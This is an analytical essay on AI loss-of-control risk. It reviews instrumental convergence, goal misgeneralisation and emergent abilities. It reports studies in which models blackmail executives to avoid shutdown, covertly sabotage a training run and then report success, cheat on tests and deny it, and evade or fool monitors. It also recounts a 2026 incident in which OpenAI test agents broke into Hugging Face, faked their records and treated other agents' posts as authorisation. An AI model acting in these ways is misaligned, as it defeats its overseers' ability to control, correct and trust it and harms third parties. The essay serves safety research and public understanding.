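The objection that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random is harder to answer. Developers train their systems to accept correction. If that training makes shutdown the best outcome for the agent in 99 cases out of 100, the agent accepts shutdown in those 99 cases, however many other outcomes it gives up. Defenders of the argument reply that the random draw represents developers' ignorance, since they cannot read a system's goals from its weights. They add that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, which a switched-off agent cannot do. Not knowing which goal a system has is no evidence that all goals are equally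 likely, so the second reply is stronger. It identifies a known pressure in training, which is some evidence of the direction in which training may go wrong.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would then favour. Gallow still finds the effect weak. Such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list. A bias also need not make a choice likely. If an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from, doubling the chance of one only raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%. This point is less reassuring about shutdown, because most of the 1,000 plans may require the agent to stay on.

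Even the bias towards keeping the same goal is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent that drops its goal isn't failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has the goal. For example, an agent that stops caring about donations isn't irrational if it raises none. A reply on the forum LessWrong, under a post with the same title, is that developers will probably build agents that judge the whole future by their present goals, roughly as people do. Such an agent would count a future change of goal as a loss. I find the reply persuasive as a prediction about engineering, though it concedes that rationality alone doesn't make an agent resist changes to its goal.

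*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support his conclusion that AI would be dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne object instead to the last step of the argument. An AI might desire power but not strongly enough to destroy humanity for it, just as a state can seek power without obliterating its neighbours, perhaps because it cares a little about the people in them. But states also hold back because their neighbours can retaliate, and people might be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence. Loss of control also does not require extinction, since an agent with a mild preference for staying switched on could still resist correction if it had little to lose by resisting.

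### Two ways that training goes wrong

The theory leaves open which goals training produces. A badly specified target can produce an unwanted goal. A developer who wants working code may reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, but the model can score just as well by tampering with the tests. In an Anthropic experiment that The Decoder describes, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors, deceive and sabotage, although nobody had rewarded it for these behaviors. Strict instructions not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely.

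Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment is better evidence of what cheating leads to than of how often models discover it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models cheated on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A closely related DeepSeek model without the same reinforcement learning cheated much less on identical tasks.

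A model can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The experimenters always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score throughout training, so more training of the same kind could not have separated them. Moving the coin during training fixes the problem, but only if somebody thinks to do it.

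### What models do when tests tempt them

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides a concrete example of this worry. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and models from other developers often did so too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from such a run, in which the model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal. This reasoning is very close to the second premise of the argument above, although the experimenters had assigned the goal and given the model access to the blackmail material.

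Newer models are no longer fooled so easily by that scenario, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for others. In one, an agent works at a fictional AI laboratory on a training run meant to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros so that the run appeared to work but changed nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

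Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models on the scenario, with 20 trials each. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 trials, covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never interfered covertly. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the run without permission in 13 of its 20 trials, but told the team.

The models seem to have acted on a moral objection, on behalf of another model, rather than to save themselves or gain power. In one run of a second scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors. In another run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but an agent that overrides its user whenever it judges the cause good enough is hard to control, and its judgement may be wrong.

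These rates do not predict how often agents will sabotage real work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is less dramatic but easier to compare across models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

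| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to the models closest to it means little. But errors of this size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

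The results also depend on the kind of task. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, which gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated by looking up published solutions or reading answers from the test's own files.

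Dreadnode then forbade cheating, and in the strictest version listed the banned methods and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. An agent that cheats without a warning may have misunderstood what its user wanted, but that explanation is less plausible once the user has explicitly banned cheating.

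### Training the misbehaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the Claude 4 models' blackmail mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In their account, good behaviour in chat did not carry over when the models acted as agents, and in this unfamiliar setting they fell back on patterns from pre-training, where the data includes much science fiction about rebellious machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

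This explanation differs from instrumental convergence because a model can continue a familiar story without having worked out that survival serves its goal. It also suggests a different remedy, since better stories should help if stories are part of the cause. In one experiment, training on fictional accounts of well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

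One set of experiments compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to resist misbehaving. Before this training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, matched that result with a twenty-eighth of the data. The rate was 19% when Claude did not first rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's principles.

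The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit. Training on imitations of the test, by contrast, can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over to some distant tests. They found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself, and they did not expect their methods to stop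 a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet the later Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

### Whether more capable models misbehave more

Some evidence suggests that misbehaviour rises with capability. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later and more capable o3 did so in 88%, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The increase may partly reflect better hacking skills, since a model that is willing to change the file is less likely to try if it doesn't see how.

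*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tested several of Alibaba's Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the models more capable and also raised their scores for misaligned motives. But across all 13 models in the study, capability alone did not explain the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often in simulated scenarios where a model could pursue a harmful aim and evade a monitor.

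However, the Claude models' blackmail rate fell from 96% to zero as they became more capable. The best models in Gray Swan's table are also among the most capable on the market, and newer versions mostly improve on older ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that capable models can also help correct alignment failures. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

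The evidence doesn't show misbehavior steadily rising or falling as models become more capable. Reinforcement learning that rewards results can teach a model to cheat. Careful safety training can counter this, but developers differ greatly in how well they balance the two. Capability by itself seems to have less effect on how often a model misbehaves than on how much damage its misbehavior does.

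However, these improvements are a poor guide to superintelligence because they concern failures that people can already recognise and score. Chen and colleagues chose such failures for that reason, and contrast them with tasks where flawed human judgement would let errors through. An Anthropic researcher likewise calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Failures may also be getting harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and written reasoning is what exposed Gemini's plan to plant the file of zeros.

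## What agents at AI companies did without permission in 2026

Most of the misbehaviour described so far took place in scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. AI companies also run large numbers of agents on real work and routine tests, usually out of public view. Two investigations in 2026 revealed some of what those agents do.

### METR's look inside four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI and how fast it is improving. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company as a whole, rather than one model at its release, so it could include unreleased models.

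The main question was whether agents inside these companies could set up what METR calls a rogue deployment, in which agents keep working on their own although no person knows about it or has allowed it. An agent would do this if, for example, it finished its task and secretly kept copies of itself running on the company's chips. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which closely match capability, propensity and deployment environment, the three conditions for loss of control.

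According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are the skills an agent would need to hide from a security team.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished, and some of these actions were egregious. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done so to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to staged tests like the blackmail scenario and relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own evaluations. It therefore found that the agents' motive was an excessive drive to complete the task, and a rogue deployment would have to serve that drive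 in some way.

The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher could plan in private, however, and METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The best models of early 2026 still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where monitors could read it. This protection will weaken if later models need to write down less of their reasoning.

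METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The finding does not mean that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

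METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so the public cannot tell whether others started and dropped out. Companies could not veto the report, but they could redact or anonymise unpublished facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. For the same reason, it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

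Most of these pressures would make a report milder, so they give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible. The reassuring part of the finding, that such deployments could not have lasted, calls for more caution.

### How a security test became a break-in

Four months later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are both from 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

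In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products.

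Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent stuck on such a task would start looking for a way to cheat, and often found a shared store of software packages, where it could see traces of other agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the shared store asking other agents for a missing file |
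| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store, and OpenAI rebuilds it, erasing the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up new message boards within about a day |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
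| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join the attack |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster; OpenAI notices, stops the test and finds the link to Hugging Face |

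By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but nearly all the agents that saw the attack being organised joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew quickly took part.

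The campaign by OpenAI's agents lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded failed. But OpenAI found that its agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

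### What the agents were after

The investigation found that the agents broke into Hugging Face because they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that private data there would help. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The break-in had at first looked like an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July, before these findings, that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database.

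OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained these agents nothing. Any of them could have submitted the flag on the first night and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. But the agents' messages and projects suggest the same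 motive.

The behaviour is reward hacking on a far larger scale than in the laboratory tests. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

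The investigators found no agent that alerted a human. Only three to six considered it, and they dropped the idea because reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it, though none of them looked for one. A clear reporting channel might have helped a little, but it would not have changed the behaviour of the hundreds of agents that never considered reporting.

Some agents instead accepted posts on the message board as authorisation. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" The agent did stop and ask before a consequential action, as a level 4 agent should, but no human was involved in approving it, which is the danger of counting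 other AI agents as users who can give approval.

### The warnings, and how the attack ended

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the shared store as a message board and a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the same agents' activity crashed the store. The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the store, and testing resumed the next day. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

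On 27 June, someone with the power to stop the agents looked at what they were doing and judged it acceptable. This supports the critics who doubt that a human in the loop prevents much harm. It also shows that a warning is of little use unless it reaches someone who understands it. OpenAI has accepted that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

Automatic monitoring might have done better. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after improving its monitors with hindsight.

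The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that point. There is no sign that anyone stopped the agents to protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't yet know of the attack.

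Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts, and it cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. To reconstruct the attack, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model instead.

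Agents continued to move through OpenAI's own systems for another week. On 19 July, some agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the shared store. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. OpenAI took more than two months to understand what it was dealing with, but people regained control fairly quickly after that.

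### Warning shot or freak accident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and says that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, agrees and fears there may not be another warning this clear. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to an AI takeover. This is an impression, and the rest of the way could be much harder.

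Cotra is concerned partly because the agents tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, though all the ones they noticed were small experiments. The agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. But human reviewers rely on the same transcripts, so an agent that wanted to deceive them could use the same methods.

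Much of the evidence for a milder reading of the incident comes from OpenAI. Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required three unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The models also ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample it checked.

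These results are good evidence that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. However, they come from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when there are enough agents. Applied evenly, it would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents could not have run such a large joint campaign, but it took only one to find the credentials and one to make the first breach. Companies also have to train and test their most capable models before release, often with some safeguards off, so future systems will run in this unprotected setting too.

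The claim that the circumstances were a rare coincidence is weaker. Companies want persistent agents that work together, and OpenAI had trained the research model for both. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so impossible tasks were not unique to one test run. Agents in other runs had also built message boards in May and June. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication both increased as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

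Some people at Hugging Face also saw restraint in the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical review, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that whenever it sent a cloud service a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, although it went on using stolen credentials. This restraint makes the agents less frightening than a malicious attacker with the same skills, but it is little evidence that the companies controlled them, because nobody at either company had any influence over what the agents refused to do.

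People did stop the agents, though the sudden halt on 12 July helped. It is unknown whether the agents would otherwise have gone further. The terms that OpenAI and the investigators agreed did not cover that question, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the research model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact unpublished information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls.

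### How much was autonomy, and how much surprise

The incident supports the claim that autonomy lets errors grow. The agents ran for days with nobody approving their actions, which is level 5 autonomy without the observer. OpenAI relied on a restricted environment, but the agents were capable enough to extend their access beyond it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model and tended to respond to the message board in the same way, so the 700 attackers are closer to one repeated failure than to 700 separate ones. METR's report adds that autonomous work inside the companies had already made rogue deployments possible by March, and that these remained fragile partly because the agents were not skilled at hiding.

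The July agents' behaviour was only partly unexpected. METR had warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would soon become plausible. The July agents did not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them itself, but they showed much of the organisation that one would need. Cotra, who had worked on these risks for METR, still began the investigation expecting a handful of agents rather than 1,200, and perhaps some stray notes rather than an active message board. Cotra was also surprised that the agents were not mainly after the answers, that some sacrificed their own chances on the test to help the rest, and that they worked so hard to manipulate their records.

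Some of this surprise came from how little OpenAI had disclosed by then, and its own staff had seen the message board in May. But nobody seems to have foreseen how much the agents could do together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. A company that tests its agents one at a time would miss such an ability, even if it measured each agent accurately.

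Both cases count as deviation on Apollo Research's scale. A small rogue deployment of the kind METR thought plausible would count as long as the company could find it and shut it down. Neither company has published a total cost for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI mentions significant expense and research delays, but the known damage does not suggest a total of roughly $1.4 billion, where bounded loss of control begins. Strict loss of control does not apply because people stopped the agents. The attack was far more persistent, though, than the database deletion used to illustrate deviation. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, and they had a new one within about a day of the restart.

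## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Although the teamwork of OpenAI's agents came as a surprise, developers can predict quite well, before they train a new model, how accurately it will predict text on average. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a number called the loss measures how far off its guesses are. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero if the model was certain of that token and about 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance.

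A scaling law is a formula that relates the average loss to the amount of data, the computing power or the size of the model. For a model with *N* parameters (another word for weights), a common form is

loss = (*N* / *c*)^α,

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative. If α were −0.1, ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by about 21%, whether the model grew from one billion to ten or from ten billion to a hundred. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a ten-million-fold range.

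A model's average loss is a poor measure of any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a million of the training text is the answer to a sum. If a model raises the probability it assigns to those answers from 10% to nearly 100%, its average loss falls by only about 0.0000023, too little to notice on a chart. A developer can therefore accurately predict the loss of next year's model and still not know whether it will be able to add.

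### Abilities that small models lacked

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training calculations (FLOPs). Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computing to make the same jump.

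Experts have also misjudged why a model lacked an ability. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the problem and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with much the same design and about eight times as much computation.

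The model size at which an ability appears varies, however. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because Google trained it on better data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar results with 11 billion. The computing power used to train a model is therefore only a rough guide to what it can do.

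### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and the score counts only completely correct answers, its score on an answer of *L* digits is roughly *p*^*L*. This score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, even if *p* rises steadily.

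The same holds for any task made of steps that must all succeed. If a task has 30 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

| Success per step | Success on all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

When a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds only four percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps has about a 90% chance of failing every task in a test of 100, in which case its developer could not tell it from a model with no ability.

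Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3. When they used more test questions, even the small versions beat chance at arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer either full marks or none. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the score reflected the probability the model gave the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

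Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it did not explain why models got better at the individual steps or when the jump would come. Schaeffer drew a more comforting conclusion and told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

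### Why smooth progress can still end in sudden harm

That is reassuring about what happens inside models but less so about what they will do, because many real projects also succeed only if every step does. An agent that has found a password, broken into another company's computers and copied its own weights there has not escaped if it can't run the copy. If the whole project takes 30 steps, improving from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the chance of success from about 4% to about 74%. Useful work is often similar. For example, customers cannot use a payment system if one of its 30 components fails.

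Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success:

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. This is one way to explain how METR's time horizons can keep doubling while scores on short tests hardly change.

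Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. But even for the best of the seven tested this way, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 words. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes already in the conversation made new ones more likely. Making the models larger did not eliminate this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

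The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of steps, can tell when one has failed and may try each up to three times. Its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and its chance of completing all 30 steps rises from 0.1% to 79%, with no change to the model. This assumes that each try is independent and that failures do no lasting damage. Attacks on computers often nearly meet the second condition. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face even though most of the actions they took against it failed.

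Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each of 30 harmful steps, and one catch is enough to stop the agent, the agent gets through only 4% of the time. But a monitor that doesn't recognise a particular kind of attack may miss all 30 steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many jumps are predictable in principle. But to predict them in practice, a developer has to know which steps matter, measure each one, and guess how many tries the agent will get. A developer who doesn't do this will find the harm just as sudden as if the model's abilities had jumped.

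### Skills that models learn all at once

The choice of score does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two large multiple-choice exams over the course of training, using the usual score and two that give partial credit. On all three scores, the models began to improve only once their loss had fallen below a certain level.

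Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both views. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. As the models grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually. Someone who trains only one model of each size will therefore see a jump wherever one model happens to fail and the next size up happens to succeed.

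Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset part of its last layer in 80 different ways and continued training it on a mix of news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version never learned to give valid answers and scored near zero, while others scored at least as well as guessing. Every copy of a version three times as large learned to give valid answers.

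If large models behave like this at the edge of their abilities, forecasters can at best give the probability that a new model will have a skill. An AI company usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot tell whether the result was typical. But the experiments used small models, and skills became more reliable with size, so luck may matter less for abilities well within a leading model's limits.

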